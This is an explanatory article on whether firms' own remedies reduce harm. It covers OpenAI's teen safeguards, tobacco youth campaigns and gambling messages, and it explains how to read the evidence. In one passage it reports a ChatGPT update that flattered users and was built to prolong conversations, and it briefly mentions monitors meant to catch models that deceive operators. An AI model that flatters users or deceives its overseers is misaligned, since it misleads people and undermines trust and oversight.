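# When firms build the remedies for harms their own AI products cause

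## What is a company-built remedy, and why might it not be trusted?

A company-built remedy is a tool, feature, campaign or monitoring system that a firm makes or pays for to reduce the harm its own product causes. Tobacco companies have run programmes telling teenagers not to smoke. Gambling and alcohol companies advertise moderation, and social media companies give parents controls over their children's accounts. More recently, AI chatbot companies have introduced parental controls, software that estimates a user's age, referrals to crisis lines and reminders to take a break. Such remedies might not be reliable, because the firm that builds them often earns more when people use its product more.

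OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is a good first example. It added protections for teenagers in stages and published an explanation of each.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

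Parental controls followed on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent sends an invitation and, once the teenager accepts, the teenager's account becomes a linked account, which lets the parent change its settings and receive alerts. The parent can set quiet hours when ChatGPT will not work, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. Linking also turns on a filter for graphic content, viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. When software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case and alerts the parent if they see acute distress.

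All of this depended on a family setting it up, so OpenAI introduced age prediction for everyone else. It announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which ranked teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom, and began the rollout on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, when and how the account is used, and the age the user gave. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, the content filter turns on automatically. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

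In July 2026 OpenAI expanded the alerts to also notify parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity. The new alerts exclude fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger, according to an update to *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the German edition of OpenAI's parental controls page. Three days later, in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in the app.

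ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on 18 August 2026, combines these pieces in one mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users in this mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The mode adds cues that ChatGPT is an AI, parent alerts about eating disorders, and reminders that steer teenagers who want finished homework answers towards guided questions. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the mode to free and paid personal accounts worldwide, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September.

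TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) distinguishes two layers of protection. Every account that OpenAI identifies as a teenager's gets the protections that are on by default, but only families who link accounts get the parental controls and alerts. OpenAI's help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says the content filter and alerts are on by default once accounts are linked, along with voice, image generation and the use of conversations to improve the models. Quiet hours, the one setting that stops use altogether, are off until a parent finds the setting and turns it on, possibly because families keep different hours. Parents cannot read conversations. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, though the parent is notified if the teenager does it.

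### Three kinds of remedy

A safety tool is a control that limits what a user can see or do, such as the content filter, quiet hours, or the switch that removes image generation.

Wellbeing features, such as break reminders, crisis referrals and cues that ChatGPT is an AI, are meant to protect the user's mental health or time. They leave the choice with the user, so a teenager can close a break reminder and keep typing.

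A monitoring system uses software and staff to check how people use a product, or how an AI model behaves, for signs of danger. OpenAI's self-harm alert system, for example, monitors users. AI companies also use systems that monitor their own models, to catch any that deceive their operators or get round their restrictions, and the same doubts apply to those systems.

These kinds of remedy overlap in practice. Age prediction is a form of monitoring because it uses data on how people use their accounts, but its purpose is to decide who gets the safety tools. If a minor is classified as an adult, even a filter that works perfectly won't protect them.

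### The conflict of interest

Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, and many firms make money from it. A remedy that works may reduce engagement, as when a break reminder leads someone to end a session.

OpenAI makes money from subscriptions and, since 2026, from advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company said it would test adverts for American adults on its free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so OpenAI can sell more advertising in a longer conversation. Free users can opt out of adverts, but they then get fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

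The link between teenagers' use and company income is less direct than critics sometimes assume. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company shows no adverts in accounts that it treats as under 18, so it loses no advertising income when one of those users logs off. It could still lose a regular user, and perhaps a future paying one. Age prediction itself can also affect advertising income. A cautious system will put some adults in the teen mode, where they see no adverts until they prove their age, while a lax one will leave some teenagers in the adult product, where they see adverts. OpenAI says it chooses the safer setting when it is unsure, but neither of its explanations of age prediction gives an error rate.

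OpenAI denies that engagement drives its decisions. In its advertising principles, the company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue. In July 2026 it also promised to put teen safety first, even where that conflicts with other goals. Its record from 2025 is more mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and the two reporters described a candidate update called HH internally. Users in a trial preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered people, but OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025. That October, after a safer model had replaced the flattering one, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and circulated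 a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

A company can set a target for daily users and still keep a promise not to maximise time spent, because the two are different measures. But the target gives the team responsible for it a reason to hesitate over any feature that persuades people to stay away for a day. That is a conflict of interest, even if everyone acts in good faith.

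Sometimes a company releases a safeguard alongside a feature that can work against it. OpenAI instructs ChatGPT not to encourage emotional dependence in users under 18 or imply to them that it has feelings. Yet in the same teen mode, a user can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky pointed this out on the day of the launch in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for children.

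### Why the firm may still be the right one to build it

The argument for company-built remedies is that only the firm can see users' conversations. OpenAI analysed a sample of them after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. No school, doctor or regulator could have produced that figure. If a teenager writes about suicide at two in the morning, only the company's software can detect it at the time.

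The firm can also change the product quickly. Users began complaining about HH as soon as it came out on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The firm also knows how the product works. OpenAI's own teams traced the flattery to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. An outside body would have needed access to the training process to investigate the cause.

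These strong arguments explain why proposals to bar firms from building remedies tend to fail. But a firm may not do everything these arguments show it can do. For years OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its withdrawal of HH was also incomplete, since it went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the too-flattering ones. The deeper difficulty comes from the same access to conversations that gives the firm its advantage. If only the company can see the conversations, only the company can check whether the remedy works, unless it lets somebody else look.

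### Four questions about any remedy

People who argue about company-built remedies are often answering different questions:

1. Does the remedy do what the firm advertises?
2. Do people use it?
3. Does it reduce the harm?
4. What else does it achieve for the firm?

OpenAI advertises alerts that notify parents when a teenager types something alarming, and whether they work depends on engineering and staffing. OpenAI cautions that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Torney and Radesky wanted to know how long notifications take and how often the system fails to send one, because unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. Their colleagues at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute have since published test results in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026.

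Even an alert that works perfectly cannot help a family that has not linked its accounts. Someone has to send an invitation, someone else has to accept it, and the teenager has to stay logged in and keep the accounts linked. Torney and Radesky asked how many parents and teenagers had signed up, and warned that parental controls on social media do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

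Even if the alerts arrive and millions of families use them, they may not reduce the harm. A teenager who expects an alert may move to a different chatbot or stop confiding in anyone. A frightened parent may handle the conversation badly. Or the alert may bring help in time, as intended. Whether the alerts reduce harm is the question that firms and critics both find hardest to answer.

A firm can also benefit from building its own remedy. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the product as it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people. Visible protections can help a company's reputation at such a time and persuade legislators that a law can wait. They can also make it easier for the company to do something else it wants to do. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) noted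 that age prediction arrived as the company was preparing to allow adult content, and OpenAI said openly that the system would let it "treat adults like adults". In July 2026, OpenAI described its teen safeguards in a post arguing against keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood.

None of this makes the remedies a sham. A seat belt that improves a carmaker's reputation still protects the passenger. The mistake is to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another, as when a company cites the number of tools it has launched as proof of safety, or a critic cites a tool's public relations value as proof that it fails.

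### How to read the evidence

To learn whether a remedy reduces harm, researchers need an outcome measure, which tracks the harm itself, such as smoking or hours of use, rather than the number of tools launched or adverts seen. OpenAI now publishes evaluations of how its models respond to difficult prompts from under-18 users. These are useful, but they measure the models' answers, not what happens to the teenagers.

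Researchers also need a fair comparison, and the best way to get one is a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to two groups, give the remedy to only one, and compare outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the remedy. Technology companies routinely run such experiments, which they call A/B tests. HH won one of these tests, which measured, among other things, how often people came back. A company that runs A/B tests could use one to find out whether a break reminder gets people to bed earlier.

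In an observational study, researchers compare people who already differ, such as teenagers with linked accounts and teenagers without, rather than assigning them to groups. Families who link accounts may be more watchful in general, in which case their children would do better even if the controls were useless. Or they may link accounts because a child is already in trouble, which would make good controls look harmful. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they recorded.

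One piece of research can contain both designs. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* described a pair of studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. One was observational and combined a survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users with an analysis of more than 4 million of their conversations. For the other, the researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month and randomly assigned them to text or voice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Only the voice result comes from the random assignment, because participants decided for themselves how long to chat. Long use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted longer.

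Many studies report their findings as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Odds are the number of people who have the outcome divided by the number who do not. In an experiment on a break reminder, for example, the outcome might be using a chatbot after midnight.

| Group | Used it after midnight | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 teenagers without the reminder | 6 | 94 | 6 ÷ 94 = 0.064 |
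| 100 teenagers with the reminder | 18 | 82 | 18 ÷ 82 = 0.220 |

Dividing 0.220 by 0.064 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that late-night use was less common with the reminder. In this invented case the reminder had a backfire effect, meaning that it increased the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

An odds ratio of 3.4 can mean three times as many, not 3.4 times, as when 18 in 100 is compared with 6 in 100. The two figures are close when the outcome is rare and differ more when it is common. For example, 90 in 100 is also three times 30 in 100, but the odds ratio is 21. It helps to look for the percentages as well.

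Any such figure is uncertain when the groups are small, so researchers usually report it with a range called the 95% confidence interval. For the table above, the interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 9.1, which is consistent with either a modest backfire or a very large one. If the range had included 1, the data would also have been consistent with the reminder having no effect.

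## Did tobacco companies' youth programmes reduce smoking?

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, said in 2006 that it had spent more than $1 billion on preventing youth smoking. No independent evaluation, meaning one whose design, data and publication the firm does not control, has shown that this spending reduced youth smoking. Some studies suggest that certain prevention adverts by tobacco companies made teenagers more likely to smoke, although that evidence is weaker than the industry's critics tend to admit.

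Cigarettes are simpler and far deadlier than chatbots, but the tobacco record is unusually useful because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Researchers could then compare what the companies told the public with what their executives told each other.

### The programmes

Philip Morris ran its best-known campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", on television and in magazines from 1998 to 2002. According to *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), a U.S. Surgeon General's report, the company aimed the campaign at children aged 10 to 14. The adverts showed appealing young people who had firmly decided not to smoke and gave reasons such as "my mind" and "my body". Lorillard, another American cigarette company, ran "Tobacco Is Whacko if You're a Teen" from 1999 to 2004 in youth magazines and on cable channels such as MTV and ESPN.

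Both companies also advertised to parents. Philip Morris's "Talk. They'll Listen", which ran from 1999 until late 2006, urged parents to discuss smoking with their children. Lorillard eventually replaced its adverts for teenagers with a campaign called "Parents. The Best Thing Between Kids and Cigarettes".

Philip Morris also gave schools more than $37 million for LifeSkills Training, a drug-prevention course, and distributed schoolbook covers that carried its slogan and name. It gave 4-H, a national youth organisation, $1.7 million to design a prevention programme, but 27 of the 50 state branches refused to take part.

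In the same years, teenagers also saw a very different campaign called "truth", which the American Legacy Foundation launched nationally in 2000. The foundation was a non-profit set up with money from the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with American states. Tobacco money therefore paid for both campaigns, but the companies chose the messages of only one. The "truth" adverts featured rebellious teenagers who looked as if they might smoke, and presented facts about how cigarette companies marketed their products and hid the health effects. Lorillard argued in court that the adverts vilified the industry and broke the terms of the settlement, but a Delaware court rejected the claim, according to SHOOT, an advertising trade magazine.

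Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 tobacco industry documents in 2002 and found no evidence that the industry's youth programmes had ever discussed nicotine addiction or other dangers of smoking. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), the university's account of their paper, says the programmes often presented smoking as a choice for adults. That message risks making smoking more attractive to teenagers who want to seem grown up.

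Television ratings from 1999 to 2003 show that teenagers saw about as much smoking-prevention advertising from Philip Morris and Lorillard as from all state and national tobacco control programmes combined. Adults saw even more of the companies' adverts than teenagers did. The campaigns for parents may partly explain this, but reaching adults also suited the companies, which were facing lawsuits and wanted the public to think better of them.

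### What happened when teenagers saw the adverts

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised experiment at a large high school in California. In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006) assigned 832 pupils aged 14 to 17 to watch five adverts. One group saw prevention adverts from Philip Morris or Lorillard, another saw "truth" adverts, and a control group saw adverts about drunk driving. The researchers tested for a backfire effect, but intention to smoke did not differ across the three groups.

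Pupils who had watched the companies' adverts did come away more sympathetic to the industry. They were more likely, for example, to agree that cigarette companies get too much blame for young people smoking. Henriksen and colleagues concluded that such adverts were likely to do more harm than good. Their result on intention doesn't support a conclusion that strong, but they had good evidence that the adverts improved the companies' image.

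The experiment measured reactions straight after one viewing, and the "truth" adverts didn't change intentions either. But a few adverts can change intentions. In another California experiment, from 2006, Pechmann and Reibling showed 1,725 ninth-graders (aged about 14 or 15) a television programme containing adverts. Adverts about young people with serious smoking-related diseases reduced intention to smoke, but adverts with social themes, including all of the tobacco companies' adverts, did not.

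Most of the evidence suggests that the adverts failed because of what they contained rather than who paid for them. When Biener surveyed 733 Massachusetts teenagers in 2002, they rated the state's adverts about illness as more effective than both Philip Morris's adverts and the state adverts that did not mention illness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, showed eight adverts to 125 pupils in Beijing and Kunming. "Think. Don't Smoke" was rated least effective by 34 pupils, but 25 chose an American government advert about what smoking does to your looks, and 47 chose one in which a celebrity urged people not to smoke. Public bodies can also make weak adverts, but a tobacco company has a reason to prefer them.

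Experiments of this kind can't show what happens over months of ordinary television, so other researchers turned to surveys. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues published the first large one in 2002. They interviewed nationally representative samples of 12- to 17-year-olds before the national launch of "truth" and ten months after it. Teenagers who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to intend to smoke in the next year and less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business. Teenagers who remembered "truth" showed the opposite pattern, although Slater notes in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, a review of the research, that the result for intention to smoke fell just short of statistical significance.

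*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) surveyed the same pupils in seven communities three times between 2000 and 2002, whereas Farrelly's team had previously interviewed different teenagers each time. Of the 34,740 pupils at the start, 16,327 completed all three surveys. The researchers measured each campaign's effect by comparing pupils who often remembered seeing it with pupils who rarely did, adjusting for differences such as age, friends who smoked and taste for risk.

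Among pupils who did not smoke at the start, those with high recall of "truth" were less likely to have become smokers by the third wave (odds ratio 0.75). Recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" made no difference to who took up smoking. But among pupils who had said at the start that they would not smoke soon, those with high recall of it were more likely to have changed their minds (odds ratio 1.76). The campaign did have some success with pupils who were already unlikely to smoke, since those who remembered it well were more likely to disapprove of smoking by people their age (odds ratio 1.41). It had almost no effect on the attitudes of pupils at high risk of smoking.

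In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) used commercial ratings, rather than teenagers' memories, to work out how many prevention adverts the average teenager had seen in each of 75 American media markets, the areas in which stations sell advertising. They matched those figures to school surveys of 103,172 pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12 between 1999 and 2002. They controlled for individual and regional differences, tobacco policy and other anti-smoking advertising.

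The companies' youth adverts had little relation to anything. The one exception was a slightly stronger intention to smoke among eighth-graders, with an odds ratio of 1.04. The adverts for parents looked worse. In grades 10 and 12, whose pupils are mostly 15 to 18, each extra parent advert that the average teenager had seen in the previous four months went with the following changes:

| Outcome in grades 10 and 12 | Odds ratio per extra parent advert | 95% confidence interval |
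|---|---|---|
| Seeing smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Approving of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Intending to smoke in future | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Having smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.19 |

If 20 in 100 pupils smoked to begin with, an odds ratio of 1.12 would raise the number to about 22. Wakefield and colleagues suggested that older teenagers want independence and may reject a message that presents their parents as authorities.

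### How strong is the evidence?

Except for the experiments, all of this research is observational. The surveys that rely on recall are the easiest to doubt, because teenagers already drawn to smoking may pay more attention to a tobacco company's adverts and remember them better.

Slater argues that the opposite results for the two campaigns make biased recall less of a worry. The researchers measured recall in the same way for both, so any bias should have made both campaigns look good or both look bad. This argument is only partly convincing, because a teenager who likes cigarette companies might remember Philip Morris's adverts and ignore "truth", while a teenager who dislikes them might do the reverse. The surveys would then have produced the same results even if neither campaign had changed anybody's mind.

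Wakefield and colleagues avoided the recall problem by using ratings, but media markets may differ in ways that nobody measured. The size of the result is also a little suspicious, because two more smokers in every 100 is a lot to expect from one extra viewing of a television advert about talking to your children. Something else about the markets with more of these adverts could explain part of the difference.

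The method does seem able to detect adverts that work. In 2005, Emery and colleagues applied a similar method to advertising paid for by American states, and found that teenagers with more exposure to it were less likely to smoke (odds ratio 0.74). If the companies' youth adverts had worked as well as the states' did, the effect should have appeared in the ratings data.

Davis and colleagues originally planned a community experiment, in which they chose at random which of several matched communities would get extra "truth" advertising. Two communities did get much more of it, but teenagers there were only slightly more aware of the campaign than teenagers elsewhere, and there was no significant difference in smoking. The researchers then used a weaker test, comparing individuals by what they remembered. The randomised part of the study therefore provides no support for "truth", and nobody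 ran an equivalent test of "Think. Don't Smoke".

The evidence of harm in that study is also weaker than it first appears. Davis and colleagues used five measures of intention to smoke, and "Think. Don't Smoke" looked harmful on only one. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. Pupils who remembered more of the campaign did not do significantly worse than pupils who remembered a moderate amount, though a real effect would often grow with exposure. More than half of the original pupils had dropped out of the study, smokers more often than others. The researchers gave extra weight to remaining pupils who resembled those who had left, which helps but can't fully make up for the missing answers.

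Some of the evaluators had interests of their own. One of the four researchers on the Davis study worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth". Slater raises a similar concern about a 2005 evaluation by Farrelly and colleagues, which credited "truth" with about a fifth of the fall in youth smoking between 2000 and 2002. Brian Flay, a co-author of the Wakefield study, told RT Magazine (2006), a publication for respiratory therapists, that the team had suspected the result "the minute we saw the kind of ads" the companies were making. Researchers who expect a result can still report it honestly. Henriksen's team, for example, published a null result on the effect it was looking for. But it would be inconsistent to worry about Philip Morris's interest in the answer and ignore the foundation's.

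Messages from sources other than tobacco companies have backfired too. *Anti-Smoking Ads Backfire?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes research by Paek and Gunther in which students who had seen more anti-smoking messages of any kind were generally more inclined to smoke. Some gambling companies' adverts for moderation have also backfired.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that the youth adverts did not reduce smoking. Researchers used several study designs with different weaknesses, and none showed fewer teenagers smoking or intending to smoke. The evidence that the adverts increased smoking is weaker. It is strongest for the adverts aimed at parents, but even that comes mainly from one observational study. The evidence that the youth adverts made teenagers like tobacco companies more is stronger, because the randomised experiment and the surveys agree.

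### The programmes in shops

Tobacco companies also ran programmes to stop shops selling cigarettes to minors. Researchers could measure the outcome of these programmes directly by sending teenagers to buy cigarettes.

The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, introduced its "It's the Law" programme in 1990 and gave retailers decals, badges and educational material. By 1992 its president was telling state governors that the industry had distributed more than a million pieces of this material to thousands of shops. In 1991, DiFranza and Brown visited 156 retailers in Massachusetts and found seven taking part. Six of the seven were willing to sell to minors, about the same proportion as among the rest. Seven shops are too few to prove much, but a larger study in 1996 compared 40 participating shops with 40 others over 480 attempted purchases and found that the participating shops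 were just as likely to make an illegal sale.

A later programme, "We Card", added age calendars and training videos. A California study published in 2000 found that shops with "We Card" signs sold to minors about as often as shops with no signs, and more often than shops with government signs. The comparison is observational, and shops that put up government signs may have been more careful anyway. The Tobacco Institute had already announced in 1996 that "We Card" was "now making a measurable difference", while arguing that the Food and Drug Administration had no need to restrict tobacco advertising near schools.

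Philip Morris also promised, under its "Action Against Access" programme launched in 1995, to withhold the fees it paid for shelf space from any retailer caught selling to minors. At least four states sent the company lists of convicted retailers, but according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services it did not respond. After two years, it had penalised 16 shops. Former senator Warren Rudman, who audited the programme, found that the company had not fully carried it out and that retailers did not take it seriously.

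### What the companies wanted and what they measured

The internal documents help to explain why nobody fixed these programmes. In a 1991 document that Landman, Ling and Glantz found, Philip Morris said it would judge its youth initiatives by whether there were fewer bills to restrict its sales and marketing, and more laws that favoured the industry. UCSF reports that the researchers found no industry study of whether the programmes reduced smoking, but did find detailed assessments of their effect on public relations and legislation. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool.

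Other documents show the same priorities. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group, quotes a 1991 discussion paper in which the Tobacco Institute hoped its youth programme would strengthen the belief that peer pressure, rather than advertising, caused teenage smoking. In a 1995 draft speech, the head of Philip Morris warned that without quick action on sales to minors the industry would face "severe marketing restrictions in a very short time". In 1996 emails, Philip Morris executives discussed placing adverts for "Action Against Access" where legislators would be sure to see them.

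The programmes also had a more practical use in lobbying. The Tobacco Institute paid its allies among convenience stores to report proposed local laws and help campaign against them. Retailers in a 1996 industry survey considered blocking stronger policies an excellent use of "We Card". The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* describes how the industry and its allies also tried to hold back public anti-smoking campaigns in Minnesota, California, Arizona and Florida. If the companies' own adverts had no direct effect on teenage smoking but helped to prevent a public campaign that would have worked, the programmes did harm that none of the studies of teenagers could detect.

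Most of these documents date from before 1998, so they are not direct evidence of what Philip Morris wanted from "Think. Don't Smoke". The trial in *United States v. Philip Morris* also covered the later campaigns. The government sued the main cigarette manufacturers in 1999 under a law against racketeering, alleging that they had deceived the public about smoking for decades. Judge Gladys Kessler found against them in August 2006, writing that internal documents suggested the companies had designed the youth programmes "for public relations rather than efficacy in youth smoking prevention". She also found that they had made no effort to validate the programmes across the whole population, and that their advice to parents never included quitting smoking.

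Kessler also noted that in 2003 Philip Morris planned to spend $110 million on youth smoking prevention and more than $7.1 billion, about 65 times as much, on sales incentives and promotions. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which selected these passages from the ruling, is not neutral. Its Action Fund joined the case against the companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*. But an appeals court upheld the ruling in part, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* in the Tobacco Control Laws legal database. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that these appeared only in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals.

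Philip Morris had the means to measure outcomes. Its Teenage Attitudes and Behaviors Study surveyed around 20,000 people aged 11 to 17 every year, 180,000 in all between 1999 and 2007, and tracked whether they smoked and why. But when company witnesses defended the adverts in court, they relied mainly on reach, such as the claim that 90% of 10- to 14-year-olds had seen them, rather than on any measure of outcomes.

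The tobacco companies Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson funded at least one serious evaluation, a large study of LifeSkills Training. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services describes the study as showing that smoking rose after the course. Philip Morris also discussed a long-term evaluation of the 4-H programme with Tufts University in 2001, but researchers who later searched the public documents found no report of the programme's effects.

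The same surveys could have helped the company sell cigarettes. Landman, Ling and Glantz noted that the programmes gathered much the same information about teenagers that a tobacco marketer would want, including their social habits and aspirations. Trial testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice shows that the executive who ran youth smoking prevention at Philip Morris from 1998 to 2002 came directly from a job as senior vice president for marketing and sales information. The public therefore had to rely on the company's assurance that nobody misused the data, though this evidence doesn't prove that anyone did.

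### The companies' defence

The companies offered their spending as proof that they were serious. Philip Morris testified in 2005 that its youth smoking prevention department had spent $657 million since 1998, and Lorillard later put its total at more than $80 million. They said a "firewall" separated prevention research from cigarette marketing, although Philip Morris acknowledged that it rotated employees through both departments. Philip Morris also hired outside researchers and clinicians to review its materials and watch for unintended harm.

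Philip Morris can also point out that it cut back "Think. Don't Smoke" in 2002, after Farrelly and colleagues published their survey, and withdrew its television adverts for parents after the Wakefield study appeared. When schools complained about the book covers, a vice president said the company would "think long and hard" before doing anything similar. A firm that cared only about publicity might have kept the adverts running, though the bad results also hurt its image. As late as 2008, Philip Morris was still citing its own data, which the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services calls weak, to suggest that "Talk. They'll Listen" had done good.

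A better argument for the companies is that a programme executives approved to impress legislators could still have kept some children from smoking. The documents can't rule this out, so we have to look at the evaluations, which don't support it.

The practice continued in 2018, when JUUL Labs, then the maker of the most popular e-cigarette, began offering schools its own prevention course. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a study in the *Journal of Adolescent Health* which found that the course did not adequately cover the harms of products like JUUL or marketing's role in teenage use. JUUL dropped the course after a public backlash.

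### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette companies also built a remedy into the product. As smokers began to worry about cancer, manufacturers offered "light" and "low-tar" brands. Tar, the sticky residue of smoke, contains many of the substances that cause cancer. The brands' low tar ratings came in large part from rings of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke.

The ratings came from smoking machines. In the standard American test, a machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The machine never covered the ventilation holes or puffed harder because the smoke was thin, but people do both. They smoke for the nicotine, which the holes dilute along with the tar. In what researchers call compensation, they take bigger and more frequent puffs, or block the holes with their fingers or lips, until they get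 the amount of nicotine they are used to.

Smokers can cancel the benefit of the holes by taking larger and more frequent puffs. Suppose the holes halve the tar in a puff of a given size. A smoker who takes puffs one and a half times as large, and a third more of them, takes in 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.33, or about 1.0 times the original amount, while the machine still records half. Real smokers compensate to different degrees, but the machine can't measure any of this compensation.

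Slater describes a survey published in 2000 in which 49% of Americans outside Massachusetts believed that light cigarettes might reduce health risks, compared with 32% in Massachusetts, where the state had run adverts against them. Smokers who believe this have a reason to switch to light cigarettes instead of quitting. In a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Kessler found that the companies had falsely promoted these brands as less harmful "to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues", despite what they knew internally. She ordered them to stop marketing cigarettes as light or low-tar, but said she had no authority to make them pay for a programme to help smokers quit, according to CSP Daily News, a trade publication for convenience stores.

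## Do gambling and alcohol companies' safer-use campaigns work?

Experiments on the British gambling industry's safer gambling messages have mostly found no effect on gambling, and two companies' videos made viewers more likely to click on a betting offer. The evidence on alcohol is weaker. Critics have documented gaps in the health information that industry-funded charities publish, but they haven't measured whether anyone drank more as a result.

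Gambling is easier to study than smoking. People take up smoking over months, and no researcher could give teenagers cigarettes for an experiment. Adults can legally gamble on a screen within minutes, so researchers could randomly assign them to see one of the industry's own messages and then watch what they did.

### Slogans

From the mid-2010s until 2021, the British gambling industry's usual warning was "When the fun stops, stop". In *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message* (2022), Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues tested it in three experiments on adults who already gambled. The message appeared in 40% of British gambling adverts, according to the team's earlier presentation, *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling* (2020).

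In the first experiment, 506 people could accept or refuse nine bets of 10p each on the final of England's main football cup. Those who saw the message accepted 41.3% of the bets, and those who didn't accepted 37.8%. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.61, so the difference could be due to chance. Even at the most favourable end of that interval, the message would have cut the share of bets accepted only from 37.8% to about 36%.

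The industry objected that the researchers had left out the message's usual logos, that the stakes were too small, and that participants weren't gambling their own money. For the next two experiments, the researchers took updated versions of the message from the industry's website. They also paid each participant a £3 bonus for an earlier task, and participants could keep the money or gamble it.

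In the second experiment, about 1,500 people played online roulette. Each saw a yellow version of the message, a black-and-white version or no message. The yellow group bet 3.64% more of the available money than the group with no message, with a 95% range of 0% to 7.27%. The black-and-white version made no clear difference. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people could bet on football, and the message again made no clear difference. The largest effect was a 5.87% rise in the probability of betting everything, but the range ran from a 1.44% fall to a 13.20% rise.

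The largest effect in each experiment was towards more gambling, but this is poor evidence of a backfire effect. The range for the one clear result starts at zero, and the researchers examined several measures, any of which might have changed by chance. The evidence that the slogan failed to reduce gambling is much stronger. The work had university and research council funding, and no gambling company paid for it.

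The gambling industry replaced the slogan with "Take time to think" in late 2021. Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested the new slogan on 2,305 gamblers playing roulette for real money and found no credible effect on any of the four behaviours they measured (*Evaluation of the ‘take time to think’ safer gambling message*).

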